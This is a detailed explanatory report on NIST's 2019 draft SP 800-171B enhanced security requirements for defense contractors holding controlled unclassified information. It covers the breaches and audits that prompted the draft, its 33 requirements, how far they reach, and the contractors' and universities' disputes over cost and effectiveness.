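# Draft NIST SP 800-171B: limiting enhanced security to high-value defense programs, and the case of frontier AI developers

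## Why the Defense Department wanted more than its baseline for contractors

NIST Special Publication 800-171B was a draft set of security requirements for companies and universities that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on June 19, 2019, at the Defense Department's request. It added a stricter tier to the requirements that defense contractors already had to meet, and its title limited that tier to "critical programs and high value assets". Contractors disputed its cost and scope, and NIST eventually published the final version as SP 800-172. The same choice between one standard for a whole sector and the strictest security for a few has since come up again for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

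### What contractors hold, and what obliges them to protect it

The information at issue is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016), the federal rule on the subject, defines it as unclassified information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The category is broad, and NIST (2019), announcing the draft, gave examples ranging from people's names and Social Security numbers to critical defense information. Agencies used to label and handle such material in their own ways, and an executive order of November 2010 set out to create a single system.

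Much defense CUI sits on contractors' own computers because contractors produce it. A firm that develops a submarine sensor, for example, creates drawings, specifications, test data and source code on its own network. The CUI rule forbids agencies to treat that network as their own. To protect CUI there, they must use NIST SP 800-171 unless a law prescribes specific safeguards for that kind of information, or the agency and the contractor agree on protection above the "moderate" level. Moderate is the middle of the government's three levels and covers information whose loss could do serious harm. Any stricter tier for contractors therefore had to rely on one of those two exceptions, which in practice meant an agreement with the contractor.

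SP 800-171 first appeared in 2015 and contains the 110 requirements that make up the baseline. They cover such matters as who may log in and how, what users may copy to a thumb drive, how quickly a firm fixes known flaws in its software, and what it does after a break-in. Before SP 800-171 existed, the Defense Department had been writing into its contracts a selection of controls from NIST's catalog for federal agencies. NIST and the National Archives, which oversees CUI, both objected. According to NIST, the solution was a separate publication for outside organizations. SP 800-171 left out what made sense only inside government, focused on keeping information confidential, and aimed at the moderate level.

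Neither NIST's publications in this series nor the CUI rule binds a contractor directly. As the Federal Register's proposed rule *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (2025) explains, the policy has to enter the process by which agencies define their needs, invite bids and award contracts. The Defense Department did this through a clause of its acquisition regulations, DFARS 252.204-7012. The current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), required contractors to implement SP 800-171 by December 31, 2017, on every unclassified system of their own that handles the covered information. They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and put the same clause into subcontracts that involve the information, so the duty reaches firms that never deal with the Pentagon. The final rule in the Federal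 Register (2016) exempted contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial goods, but NIST still counted more than 60,000 companies under the baseline in 2019. A later amendment, which ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarizes, holds contractors to Revision 2 of SP 800-171 rather than the newest version.

NIST writes the guidance, the Department makes it binding by contract, and the contractor carries it out. This arrangement was weakest at checking compliance. NIST has no part in assessing or overseeing the clause, and contractors vouched for their own compliance until the Department set up a certification program. Self-attestation also depended on contractors understanding the requirements. In *NIST 800-171/DFARS 252-204.7012 Compliance and the DoD's Small Business Base*, written for an industry task force that surveyed 285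 respondents, Newborn, Shaw and colleagues (2019) believed that a significant portion of defense suppliers might still not know that the requirements applied to them.

### A theft, a review and an audit

In January and February 2018, hackers broke into the computers of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, the Navy's research organization for submarines and underwater weapons in Newport, Rhode Island. Nakashima and Sonne reported the theft in *China hacked a Navy contractor*, published in the Washington Post on June 8, citing unnamed American officials. According to SecurityWeek, the officials attributed it to a division of China's Ministry of State Security operating from Guangdong province. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, including material on Sea Dragon, a closely held project to give submarines a supersonic anti-ship missile. They also took sensor data, information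 from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and a Navy unit's electronic warfare library.

All of this was on an unclassified network. The officials said the material, taken together, would have counted as classified, according to HeraldNet's reprint of the Post's story, *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*. The baseline was set at the moderate level, which may well suit a single drawing or test report. But a contractor that accumulates thousands of them holds something far more valuable, and the 110 requirements did not become stricter as the collection grew.

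The press coverage goes back to one article and its anonymous sources, so the attribution rests on their word. But the Navy was clearly losing data on a serious scale. In October 2018 the Secretary of the Navy ordered an independent review, citing several significant compromises of classified and sensitive information. The resulting *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), delivered the following March, drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits. It concluded that foreign rivals had breached critical contractors "with impunity" for years, and that the Department's reliance on contractors to share information and report their own breaches had "demonstrably failed". The review was a study of management, written to alarm, and did not test any contractor's network. It also argued that because nobody can protect everything, it is vital to identify the information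 that must be protected absolutely, which the Navy and the Department were not doing adequately. This point bears directly on what NIST was about to draft.

Auditors provided firmer evidence. On June 8, 2018, the day the Post published its story, the Secretary of Defense asked the Department's Inspector General to examine how contractors protected CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General published its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) on July 23, five weeks after NIST released its draft. The published audit therefore cannot have prompted the draft, but it does show the conditions while NIST was writing.

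The auditors picked 26 firms from 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out because their contract had expired, they held no CUI, or they kept it only on government equipment. The auditors then added one firm from an earlier audit of missile defense contractors to see whether it had fixed its old problems, bringing the total to ten. One of the ten turned out to use government equipment, and the auditors looked only at a spill of classified information there, so they tested security at nine firms. These nine came from a sample that was not statistical, so their results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the sector.

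The auditors still found poor security at those nine firms. When the audit began, none had multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) working everywhere. Two fixed this during the audit, so the official count of firms without it is seven. Six firms did not fix known vulnerabilities on time, and two did not scan for vulnerabilities at all. Six let staff put CUI on removable media without adequate safeguards. Three did not properly generate and review records of activity on their systems.

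At one firm, a scan in July 2018 found 638 vulnerabilities. In September, 432 of them were still there, including 370 rated critical or high. One had been public since December 2015. Another firm had not applied a fix that the vendor released in 2011. A third left idle computers unlocked for an hour because employees complained about retyping their passwords. Its administrator said the firm lacked multifactor authentication because it was a financial hardship for small businesses.

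Some of the findings are weaker than they look because they rest on rules that did not bind contractors. SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length and no time after which an idle screen must lock. On both points the auditors held contractors to the Department's internal rules, 15 characters and 15 minutes. When the auditors recommended extending those rules to contractors, the office of the Department's chief information officer refused, saying the CUI rule prohibited it. The auditors read the same rule as allowing stricter requirements where circumstances warranted them. The two offices disagreed on this a month after NIST had published SP 800-171B, a draft set of stricter requirements.

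The audit faulted the Department as much as its contractors. Contracting offices had no process for verifying a bidder's security before awarding a contract, or for checking afterwards that the contractor had put the minimum controls in place. They did not consistently mark documents as CUI, and did not always know which contracts involved it. The auditors concluded that, as a result, the Department did not know how much of its information contractors held.

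The audit is also the source of the much-cited figure that 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Department's Cyber Crime Center from March 2015 through June 2018. This figure could overstate or understate state espionage. It includes stolen laptops and phones and accidental disclosures as well as intrusions and data thefts, but it covers only incidents that contractors noticed and reported. Bayer and colleagues thought that the Department knew of only a very small subset of the incidents taking place.

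### Requirements not met, and requirements not enough

Most of this evidence concerns contractors who had not done what their contracts already required. Gonzales, Harting and colleagues (2020) even stated in *Unclassified and Secure*, a RAND study, that no defense firm had been able to implement SP 800-171 fully as of July 2019, a year and a half after the deadline. Their cost analysis found that small firms and some medium-sized ones lacked the resources to do it. The remedy is inspection, money and technical help, and perhaps penalties. New requirements would not help a firm that cannot meet the existing 110. In a July 2018 speech that the auditors cited, the Department's chief information officer had similarly said that the overwhelming majority of incidents were preventable with basic cyber hygiene, such as regular patching.

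NIST identified a different problem, in the design of the baseline. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded attacker, usually tied to a state, that pursues a chosen target over a long time. It may establish a foothold in a network and use it to steal information or undermine a mission years after the first breach. In the notice accompanying the draft, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), NIST stated that the baseline requirements "are not designed to address the APT". A contractor could meet every requirement and remain exposed, and more inspection would not help. It would need further measures, including some that still work once the intruder is inside, because the draft acknowledges that an APT may get past even "the best protection measures", in a passage that the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts quoted at the time.

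A year later NIST softened the sentence to say that the baseline was "not designed to fully address high-end threats such as the APT". This version is easier to defend, because state hackers also exploit unpatched servers and stolen passwords, and a firm that deals with both makes their work harder.

The argument that the baseline was too weak, and not merely neglected, rested on what the 110 requirements were designed to do. It was reasonable but untested. If Gonzales and colleagues were right that no firm had fully implemented the baseline, there was no example of a foreign state stealing from a fully compliant contractor. The 2018 theft fits either explanation, because the contractor is unnamed and outsiders cannot check whether it had implemented the baseline. A skeptic could fairly have told the Department to enforce the baseline before asking for more. However, a handful of programs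 would attract the most capable attackers whatever happened in the rest of the sector, and those programs would remain exposed while tens of thousands of suppliers caught up.

The Department began building a certification program to check contractors' security and asked NIST for additional guidance. According to NIST, an "ongoing barrage of serious cyberattacks" on critical programs and high-value assets, including weapons systems, prompted the request. NIST wrote the draft in the spring of 2019 as a supplement to the baseline for CUI connected with those programs and assets. The draft would bind a contractor only where an agency wrote it into a contract, grant or other agreement.

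## The June 2019 draft and what it asked of contractors

A contractor covered by the draft would have to meet the enhanced requirements on top of the baseline's 110. The draft kept the baseline's fourteen families of requirements and its numbering. For instance, requirement 3.13.4e is the fourth enhanced requirement in the thirteenth family, system and communications protection. The "e" distinguishes it from the baseline's 3.13.4.

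Published counts of the new requirements differ. NIST gave 32 in its press release, and a law firm's summary, Hunton's *NIST Issues Draft Cybersecurity Guidelines for Federal Contractors*, has 31. The correct number is 33. ND-ISAC (2019), a cybersecurity group of about 100 defense companies, reprinted every requirement with its number when it sent NIST its comments, and the list runs to 33. Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2019), a draft of the Defense Department's certification model, reached the same total. The 33 fall into ten families:

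| Family | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (3.1) | 3 | Two-person authorization; company-issued devices only; controlled transfers between networks |
| Awareness and training (3.2) | 2 | Yearly training on advanced attackers; practical exercises |
| Configuration management (3.4) | 3 | A trusted source for approved components; automatic detection of misconfigured ones; a current inventory |
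| Identification and authentication (3.5) | 3 | Machines that prove their identity to each other; password managers; automatic blocking of unknown devices |
| Incident response (3.6) | 2 | A security operations center; a response team that can deploy within 24 hours |
| Personnel security (3.9) | 2 | Deeper and repeated screening of staff; protection of systems when doubts arise about someone with access |
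| Risk assessment (3.11) | 7 | Threat intelligence; hunting for intruders; predictive analysis; written reasons for security choices; yearly review of defenses; two on supply-chain risk |
| Security assessment (3.12) | 1 | Penetration tests at least once a year |
| System and communications protection (3.13) | 4 | Diverse components; unpredictable systems; misdirection; isolation |
| System and information integrity (3.14) | 6 | Verified software; monitoring of people and machines; control of connected devices; periodic refresh; purging of old CUI; outside threat data |

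NIST added nothing to the other four families, which Inside Government Contracts lists as audit and accountability, maintenance, media protection and physical protection.

Each requirement is a single sentence, followed by a discussion to help contractors and assessors interpret it. Scott Goodwin, an IT auditor, wrote in a guest article for the security company Tripwire that the new requirements were generally more prescriptive than the baseline. That is true of some requirements, such as those for a response team that can get within 24 hours to any location the firm has identified, and for refreshing systems twice a year. Others leave more to interpretation, and the requirement for diverse components does not specify how many kinds of component are enough.

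Looking up the underlying material did not always help either. NIST drew most of the requirements from two other publications that were still drafts, one on engineering systems to withstand attack and the other a revision of its catalog of controls for federal agencies. ND-ISAC pointed out that some of the catalog entries the draft cited were unpublished. These included two of the four entries related to the refresh requirement.

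### Defenses for a network already breached

NIST described the draft as a strategy with three components: "penetration resistant architecture", "damage limiting operations", and "designing for cyber resiliency and survivability".

An architecture resists penetration when it gives an attacker few ways in and little to reach from any one of them. Isolated networks and a ban on outside devices serve this aim. Damage-limiting operations are the daily work of an operations center and a hunting team, which find intruders and contain the harm. A survivable system keeps working or recovers quickly after an attack partly succeeds. Diverse components and periodic refreshes mainly support survivability.

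Two of the three aims therefore deal with an attacker who is already inside. A firm that expects the defenses at the edge of its network to fail sometimes must also watch the inside, and prepare it so that an intruder learns little and cannot stay long.

Survivability also involves more than confidentiality. The draft's stated purpose, according to the abstract reproduced in ICIT's *Draft NIST Special Publication 800-171B* (2019), was to protect the confidentiality of CUI. But a firm that can rebuild its servers after an attack has mostly protected the integrity and availability of its data, and the thief may still have a copy. A year later, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) added integrity and availability to the stated purpose.

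### The requirements that contractors contested

Requirement 3.6.1e called for a firm to "establish and maintain a full-time security operations center capability". Such a center is a staffed team that watches an organization's networks and responds to attacks. It counters intruders who rely on nobody watching. For example, someone with a stolen password might log in on a Saturday night and copy a few folders. The firm's computers would record this, but an administrator who checked the records once a week would find out only after the files had been taken.

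ND-ISAC took "full-time" to mean 24 hours a day, seven days a week. So did five higher-education associations (COGR, EDUCAUSE, AAU, APLU and ACE) in their joint *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment on SP 800-171B* (2019). On that reading, the main expense is staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before vacation and sick leave. The firm also needs software that collects every machine's records and flags the suspicious ones.

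NIST knew that many contractors lacked such resources, and the draft indicated how a firm might hire an outside company to provide the center. The associations wanted NIST to go further and let automated tools do much of the detecting, alerting and responding. The requirement's wording does not mention people, and a "capability" could in principle be largely software. But other requirements in the draft would be hard to meet without analysts. Under requirement 3.11.2e, firms would have to hunt for threats "that evade existing controls", which means looking for what the automated tools have missed.

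Requirement 3.13.4e, on isolation, would have changed more of a contractor's network than any other requirement in the draft. Its full text is "employ physical and logical isolation techniques in the system and security architecture". Physical isolation means using separate machines and cables. Logical isolation means using software to separate systems that may share the same hardware, for example by dividing one network into several and controlling what passes between them.

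The concern here is that an intruder will move from an easy target to a valuable one. An attacker who tricks someone in the sales department into opening a malicious attachment gains access to one unimportant computer. If that computer shares a network with the server that holds weapon designs, the attacker can look for passwords and unpatched machines that would help them reach the designs. The attacker cannot take this route if the server is isolated from that network.

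In a cost estimate published with the draft, the Defense Department said the requirement generally meant "isolating the IT environment where critical program capabilities are developed" from the systems a firm uses for other CUI or for commercial products, according to Inside Government Contracts. The Department also called it the "primary factor" in the cost of implementing the draft. A firm would have to buy a second set of servers and network equipment, set up separate accounts and give some engineers a second computer. People would still need to move files in and out, so the firm would also need the controlled transfer systems described in requirement 3.1.3e.

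Read literally, the draft's phrase "physical and logical" required firms to use both kinds of separation, and physical separation is usually more expensive. The catalog entries behind the requirement include measures that take very different amounts of work, from putting systems on separate subnetworks to using stripped-down terminals that store almost nothing. ND-ISAC asked NIST to write "physical or logical" and let the organization define which. The wording that applies to contractors today, reproduced in ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement SC.L3-3.13.4E*, allows either or both.

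Under requirement 3.1.1e, firms had to "employ dual authorization to execute critical or sensitive system and organizational operations", meaning that one person starts an operation and a second must approve it before it takes effect. The related catalog entries apply this rule to changes in a system's setup, records of activity, backups and the wiping of storage media. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password, or a disloyal administrator, could otherwise use such operations to hide a theft or make it hard to undo.

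Under the rule, a large contractor would need software that holds a command until a second administrator approves it, and would have to accept some delay. A small firm may have only one administrator and would need to hire or contract for another. The rule would make it harder for an attacker to delete the evidence of a theft, but in many cases it would not stop the theft itself. An attacker who has taken over an engineer's account can read and copy whatever the engineer can, and opening a drawing is unlikely to count as a sensitive operation.

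Requirement 3.1.2e barred outside devices by limiting system access to resources "owned, provisioned, or issued by the organization". A home laptop is an attractive way into a firm because the firm does not patch it, cannot inspect it and does not know who else uses it. An attacker who infects the laptop can wait for its owner to log in to work. To comply, the firm would have to issue computers and phones to everyone who works on the program and stop them from using their own. Under requirement 3.5.3e, automatic tools also had to refuse connections from any component that the firm did not recognize or that was badly configured.

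Consultants and engineers from partner companies would have been difficult cases because they bring well-managed machines that belong to someone else. ND-ISAC proposed admitting devices that the organization had "evaluated and approved". A partner's engineer would then not need a second laptop, but the organization would have to trust the partner to keep the engineer's existing laptop secure after the evaluation.

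The other contested requirements are less familiar outside specialist security work. Requirement 3.13.3e called for contractors to mislead attackers through "misdirection, tainting, or disinformation". A firm might set up a fake server that no employee has reason to open, so any visit would reveal an intruder, or plant false or traceable documents among the real ones. It would have to buy or build the decoys, keep them believable, and make sure its own engineers never relied on the false documents.

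Requirement 3.13.1e calls for diversity in a firm's systems, which limits how far one piece of malicious software can spread. If all of a firm's servers run the same operating system, a single flaw exposes all of them, but if they run different ones, the attack fails on some machines. The firm then has a second product to buy, patch and understand.

Under requirement 3.14.4e, firms would have to refresh their systems "from a known, trusted state at least twice annually". Reinstalling a computer from a clean copy removes software that an attacker has hidden on it, even if nobody noticed the attacker. This requires firms to keep trusted clean copies, take machines out of use while reinstalling them, and check that everything still works.

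ND-ISAC argued that twice-yearly refreshes, diverse components and the two-person rule would have minimal effect on advanced attackers. Its objection to refreshes is reasonable, because hidden software could stay on a machine for about six months between them, and an attacker who still has a valid password can return the day after one. But ND-ISAC judged each measure by whether it would defeat an attacker on its own, while NIST proposed them as layers. A refresh that forces an intruder to break in again gives the operations center another chance to notice. The specialists at member companies who supplied ND-ISAC's view knew contractors' networks well, and they also worked for the firms that would have to make the changes.

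A firm could adopt an equally effective alternative instead of meeting a requirement as written. The five higher-education associations wanted examples of such alternatives but found none in the draft, nor any guidance on how to judge whether an alternative was equally effective.

### Which systems and which contracts

The draft's requirements applied to a defense contractor only when a federal agency mandated them in a contract, grant or other agreement, and only when the contractor handled CUI that was part of a critical program or high-value asset. Even then, they covered only the components of the contractor's systems that processed, stored or transmitted that CUI, or that protected such components.

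The draft included both conditions when NIST published it, before any contractor had commented. Ron Ross, who co-wrote the draft, said in NIST's press release that the requirements would apply to only "a small percentage of programs and assets" and that individual departments and agencies would decide which. The Defense Department expected the requirements to affect fewer than one in 2,000 of the contractors that handled its CUI.

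The conditions apply to individual components, not to a contractor's whole company. They also depend on the program or asset involved, so no category of CUI triggers the requirements by itself. The same kind of test report can need the stricter protection in one program and only the baseline in another. But the conditions also cover components that "provide protection", which includes equipment that never holds any CUI, and the draft did not define "critical program".

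Suppose a 300-person company makes underwater sensors. The Navy has designated one program, a sensor for a new submarine, as critical and has written the enhanced requirements into the company's contract for it. The company has four other defense contracts that involve CUI but no critical program. It also sells depth finders to fishing boats. All employees use the same office network, login server and email system.

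The enhanced requirements apply to the server that holds the submarine sensor's drawings, the engineers' workstations, and the test computers that process the sensor's data. They also apply to the backup system, because it stores copies of the drawings, and to the email system if engineers send drawings through it. The login server and the firewall hold no drawings, but the requirements cover them because they protect the machines that do.

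A file server used only for the four other contracts has to meet only the baseline requirements, because the CUI it holds does not come from a critical program. A computer used only to design depth finders holds no CUI and does not protect any system that does, so neither set of requirements applies to it.

This division is hard to apply in practice because all 300 employees, including those who have never seen the submarine sensor, log in through a server that now needs the enhanced protections. Any change to how the company runs that server affects all of them. The natural response is to build a separate network, usually called an enclave, for the sensor program alone, with its own login server, email and backups. The company then moves the drawings and the engineers' work into the enclave and removes what remains of them from the old machines. After that, the office network needs only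 the baseline protections, except for any part that still protects the enclave.

Requirement 3.13.4e pushes the company toward an isolated enclave anyway. Isolation was the largest item in the Department's cost estimate, but it limits how many machines the other 32 requirements apply to. A company with one covered program and many ordinary ones therefore has a strong reason to isolate that program early and thoroughly.

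In August 2019, COGR, EDUCAUSE, AAU, APLU and ACE thought the costs might be limited to isolated enclaves rather than an institution's whole network, but they did not have enough information to be sure. That December, a draft from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was more definite about certification. It allowed a contractor to meet a given level for its entire network or for particular segments or enclaves.

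If the sensor company has a small operations center, it may assign its analysts to the enclave and monitor the office network less closely. Data from the four ordinary contracts would then be easier to steal than before the Navy asked for stricter security. ND-ISAC warned that a focus on the covered segments would increase the risk to all the others. The company could avoid this by hiring more analysts, at its own expense or the government's.

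The contract condition matters as much as the technical one. If the Navy considered the submarine sensor critical but left the enhanced requirements out of the contract, the company would have to meet only the baseline requirements, even on the server with the drawings. If the Navy later designated one of the four ordinary programs and amended that contract, files that had sat on the office server for years would have to move into the enclave. The company could not have predicted this from the files, because their contents would be the same as before.

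## The dispute over cost and feasibility in summer 2019

NIST published the draft together with a cost analysis from the Defense Department and asked the public to comment on both. The Department expected that the enhanced requirements would be expensive for each firm they covered, but that they would cover very few firms and that the government would usually end up paying. Many contractors and universities thought the requirements would cost too much for the organizations that might have to meet them, and some doubted that all of the measures would hinder an APT.

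### The Department's estimate

The Department's estimate that the requirements would affect fewer than one in 2,000 of its CUI contractors comes from Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, which printed the share as "less than [0.05%]". The square brackets suggest that the lawyers changed the figure when they quoted it, perhaps to correct a misplaced decimal point. The same post later gives 0.05 percent without brackets. Crowell & Moring's *Double Whammy* (2019), another law firm's note to clients, gave the share only as less than one percent.

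Of the roughly 60,000 companies under the baseline, those two ceilings of 0.05 percent and one percent would cover about 30 and 600 firms, respectively. The cost estimates suggest that the lower number is right. Crowell & Moring reported that costs could exceed $1 million, apparently for a single contractor, while COGR, EDUCAUSE, AAU, APLU and ACE reported that the Department's estimates ranged up to $66 million for all its contractors. That total averages $2.2 million per firm across 30 firms but only $110,000 across 600, which is hard to reconcile with costs above $1 million. The comparison is rough because neither account gives the period its figure covers.

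On the day NIST released the draft, AppDefects, a pseudonymous contributor to a forum for security professionals, remarked sarcastically in *The New Math* that the Department expected isolation, the largest item in its estimate, to cost more than running a security operations center over the long term. A forum post is weak evidence, but it fits Covington's account. The ranking makes sense for a large contractor that already staffs an operations center day and night, since it would pay little extra to monitor one more network but would still have to build that network. For a small firm with no center, running one could easily cost more than isolation.

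The five higher-education associations suspected that the Department had a particular group of contractors in mind when it made the estimate. They pointed out that NIST's text did not limit the requirements to that group. If other organizations had to meet the requirements, the estimate could be too low, both in total and for each organization that differed from those contractors.

The Department also described the expense as "typically being an allowable contract cost", which means a contractor may charge it to the government. This works best under a cost-reimbursement contract, where the government repays a firm's permitted expenses and adds a fee. If a firm on such a contract spends $2 million on an isolated network, the money comes mostly from the Department's budget. Whether the Department considers the network worth $2 million then matters more than whether the firm can afford it.

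Covington's lawyers noted that companies selling commercial products do not work on this basis and would have to recover the cost through their prices. A company that spends $2 million to protect a program and sells 1,000 units under it must add $2,000 to the price of each unit or accept a smaller profit. The objection is sound, but the problem probably affects few sellers, because the Department's security clause already exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf goods. It matters most for companies that adapt a commercial product to a sensitive military use.

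Reimbursement also comes late. A firm has to buy equipment and hire people before it can charge for them, and if it then loses the bid, it cannot charge them to that contract. A large contractor can often recover part of that spending through the overhead on its other government work, but a newcomer has no other government work.

### The comment record

NIST originally set a comment deadline of July 19, and on July 10 extended it to August 2. NIST's *Comments Received on Draft SP 800-171B* lists 45 submissions, only nine of which had arrived by the original deadline. Another 24 arrived on August 2, and two arrived later.

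ND-ISAC, the defense companies' cybersecurity group, still thought the comment period was too short. It complained that NIST had given industry 45 days to review more than 1,000 pages, counting other drafts released at about the same time, whereas the government had been given 120 days. The higher-education associations asked for a second, longer round of comments on a revised draft.

Johnson (2019) reported in *Making sense of DOD's cyber requirements*, an article for the trade magazine FCW, that NIST had received more than 600 responses. These were almost certainly individual comments rather than letters, because ND-ISAC alone submitted 116 numbered comments. There were fewer distinct objections than comments, since ND-ISAC pasted the same paragraph, on letting firms choose safeguards according to their own risks, into at least five of its entries. Still, the criticism was not limited to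 a few exotic measures. Victoria Pillitteri, a cybersecurity engineer at NIST, said that each requirement in the draft had received more than a dozen comments or critiques.

Thirteen universities sent their own comments in addition to the joint letter from the five associations. The contractors on NIST's list of commenters include Boeing, Raytheon, General Atomics, Leidos and SAIC. Trade groups also commented, including the Aerospace Industries Association, the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) and CTIA, which represents the wireless industry. Other comments came from research organizations that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation. The security company FireEye commented twice. DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, also sent comments.

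Few small manufacturers appear on NIST's list, although much of the argument was about what they could afford. Most of the comments listed came from large contractors, universities, trade groups and research centers. Some of these organizations had small companies as members or suppliers, but they also had their own reasons to want lighter requirements. The list leaves out some comments about cost because comments on the cost analysis went to a separate Defense Department docket, DOD-2019-OS-0072.

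### Paying for an operations center

Johnson reported that commenters called the 24-hour operations center unrealistic and cost-prohibitive for small and midsize contractors. A rough estimate supports their objection. If a firm needs five analysts for round-the-clock cover, and assuming each costs $150,000 a year including benefits, it spends $750,000 a year before buying any software. A contractor with $1 billion in revenue could easily absorb that. If the 300-person sensor company described earlier had a single covered contract worth $5 million a year, the analysts would cost 15 percent of the contract.

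Hiring an outside company, as NIST suggested, would lower the cost, because one night shift can watch twenty customers and each pays for a fraction of it. This weakens the claim that no small firm could meet the requirement. The service would still not be cheap, because someone has to connect the provider to the firm's systems and explain which activity on them is normal. The enhanced requirements might also apply to the provider's own equipment, since they extend to components that protect the covered ones.

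ND-ISAC wanted NIST either to delete the requirement or to let each organization define its own center, with wording that would suit both large and small contractors. Large contractors could run "follow the sun" centers, in which offices in different time zones take turns keeping watch. Smaller ones could use outside services, free open-source tools, and well-chosen settings for recording and monitoring activity. The higher-education associations made a similar proposal, with automated tools replacing some of the staff. Both proposals would cut costs a great deal, but they would also let each firm decide how closely to watch its network overnight, and an APT can wait for the hours when nobody is watching.

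ND-ISAC also warned that the requirement "may afford a competitive advantage to companies with already established capabilities". A company with a working center can bid for a critical program without raising its price much, while a rival must first build or rent one. Limiting the requirements to about 30 firms would not remove this advantage, because those firms would be competing for the contracts that carry the requirements. The Department might reasonably accept this and prefer companies that already watch their networks well, but it would have fewer bidders for its most important programs and could lose a small firm with unique technology. ND-ISAC's warning has some credibility because its larger member companies were likely to benefit from the advantage.

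Its other complaint, that firms would move analysts away from the rest of the network, concerned security more than money. This problem arises because the requirements apply to only part of a contractor's network. The risk would therefore be greatest at a firm with one small critical program and a great deal of ordinary CUI, and covering fewer firms would not reduce it there. The Department could have dealt with it by requiring a center that watched each contractor's whole network, at much higher cost, or by forbidding firms to reduce their existing monitoring.

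### Organizations that would rarely do critical work

The higher-education associations accepted that the costs might be justifiable for large defense contractors that routinely handle critical programs, but not for universities, which might receive such a designation only occasionally, on a single grant or contract. The distinction is a good one because much of the expense is the same whether a center protects one program or ten, which makes the cost per program highest for an organization that has only one.

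One of their member institutions estimated that running a network of decoys, developing and operating a team to hunt for intruders, and taking related steps "could easily cost it $1–$3M/year", or $5 million to $15 million over five years, for two of the 33 requirements. At that rate, those two requirements would use up the $2.2 million average implied by the Department's estimate within about two years, and possibly within one.

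This estimate comes from one unnamed university and was passed on by associations that opposed the draft, and the Department's later figures suggest that it was high. DefenseScoop reported that the Department estimated a small organization would spend $2.7 million initially and $490,000 in recurring costs to be certified against a selection of the final requirements. The recurring figure is less than half of the university's lowest estimate. However, the initial figure is above the 2019 average even though it covers a small organization and fewer requirements, which supports the critics' suspicion that the 2019 analysis underestimated costs.

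CTIA also told NIST to reconsider its assessment of the costs, which CTIA wrote "will likely be substantial", according to Inside Defense. The Defense Department, not NIST, had made the assessment. CTIA's doubt doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate, since $2.2 million is already a substantial sum for many firms. The Department could call the cost low because it was adding up the costs for a few dozen firms, while CTIA was thinking of what a company would have to pay.

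COGR, EDUCAUSE, AAU, APLU and ACE also wrote that universities could not put the measures in place during a contract negotiation, which is often brief. Many research universities are public and must follow state purchasing laws, whose procedures can take a year or more for large programs. The associations therefore asked for the requirements to be phased in over several years. They also cited a recent report that their institutions complied with the baseline better than other types of defense contractors. If the report is correct, it is harder to dismiss them as organizations that had neglected security.

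Some measures did not suit laboratories, regardless of cost. The associations described lasers, mass spectrometers and other expensive instruments that are shared across many projects and users, and that researchers keep modifying. An instrument that has changed every few weeks may have no clean copy that still works, which makes the twice-yearly refresh impractical. Restoring an old copy could mean weeks of recalibration. Covering few systems would make such cases rarer but no easier to handle. These cases are a good reason to exempt or isolate certain equipment, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement for ordinary office computers.

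The associations doubted that even companies with large security budgets could carry out everything in the draft. They cited requirement 3.13.2e, under which a firm would make its systems unpredictable to an attacker, for instance by moving data and services between machines. Crowell & Moring listed several other measures, including threat-hunting teams and tools that use AI, and said some of them "arguably do not have firm industry definitions". Neither a firm nor the Department could reliably price a measure that the industry has not defined, so the $66 million figure is less certain and could be too high or too low.

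### Doubts about whether the measures would work

A requirement can be affordable and still not be worth having. ND-ISAC attached to its letter a sheet in which specialists from member companies rated the requirements as low, moderate or high on six points. One was the requirement's value for cyber defense. The others were its impact on users, on hardware and software, on administrators, on cost and on the supply chain. These are some of the ratings:

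| Requirement | Cyber value | Users | Hardware and software | Administrators | Cost | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-issued devices only (3.1.2e) | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | High | High |
| Machines that prove their identity to each other (3.5.1e) | Moderate | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Password managers (3.5.2e) | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | High |
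| Response team that can deploy within 24 hours (3.6.2e) | Low | Low | Moderate | Low | High | High |
| Deeper and repeated screening of staff (3.9.1e) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Written reasons for security choices (3.11.4e) | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Outside threat data (3.14.6e) | Low | Low | Moderate | Low | Low | High |

The ratings distinguish objections to cost from objections to value, which the letter mostly did not. ND-ISAC considered password managers and the ban on outside devices valuable but expensive, and the traveling response team expensive and of little value. If that is right, the Department would be wasting its money on the team even if it reimbursed the full cost and only 30 firms were covered. ND-ISAC proposed a team that could "handle incidents" within 24 hours, which would allow a firm to do much of the work remotely.

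How far to trust the cyber value column is unclear. The sheet includes no test results or dollar amounts to support its ratings. ND-ISAC also gave a low value to requirement 3.14.2e, on monitoring people and machines for suspicious behavior, although a firm has little hope of finding a hidden intruder without such monitoring. ND-ISAC may have rated it low because it wanted to fold the requirement into the operations center and an existing baseline requirement. If so, the rating means that the requirement added little to the others, not that monitoring is useless. The same could be true of other low ratings.

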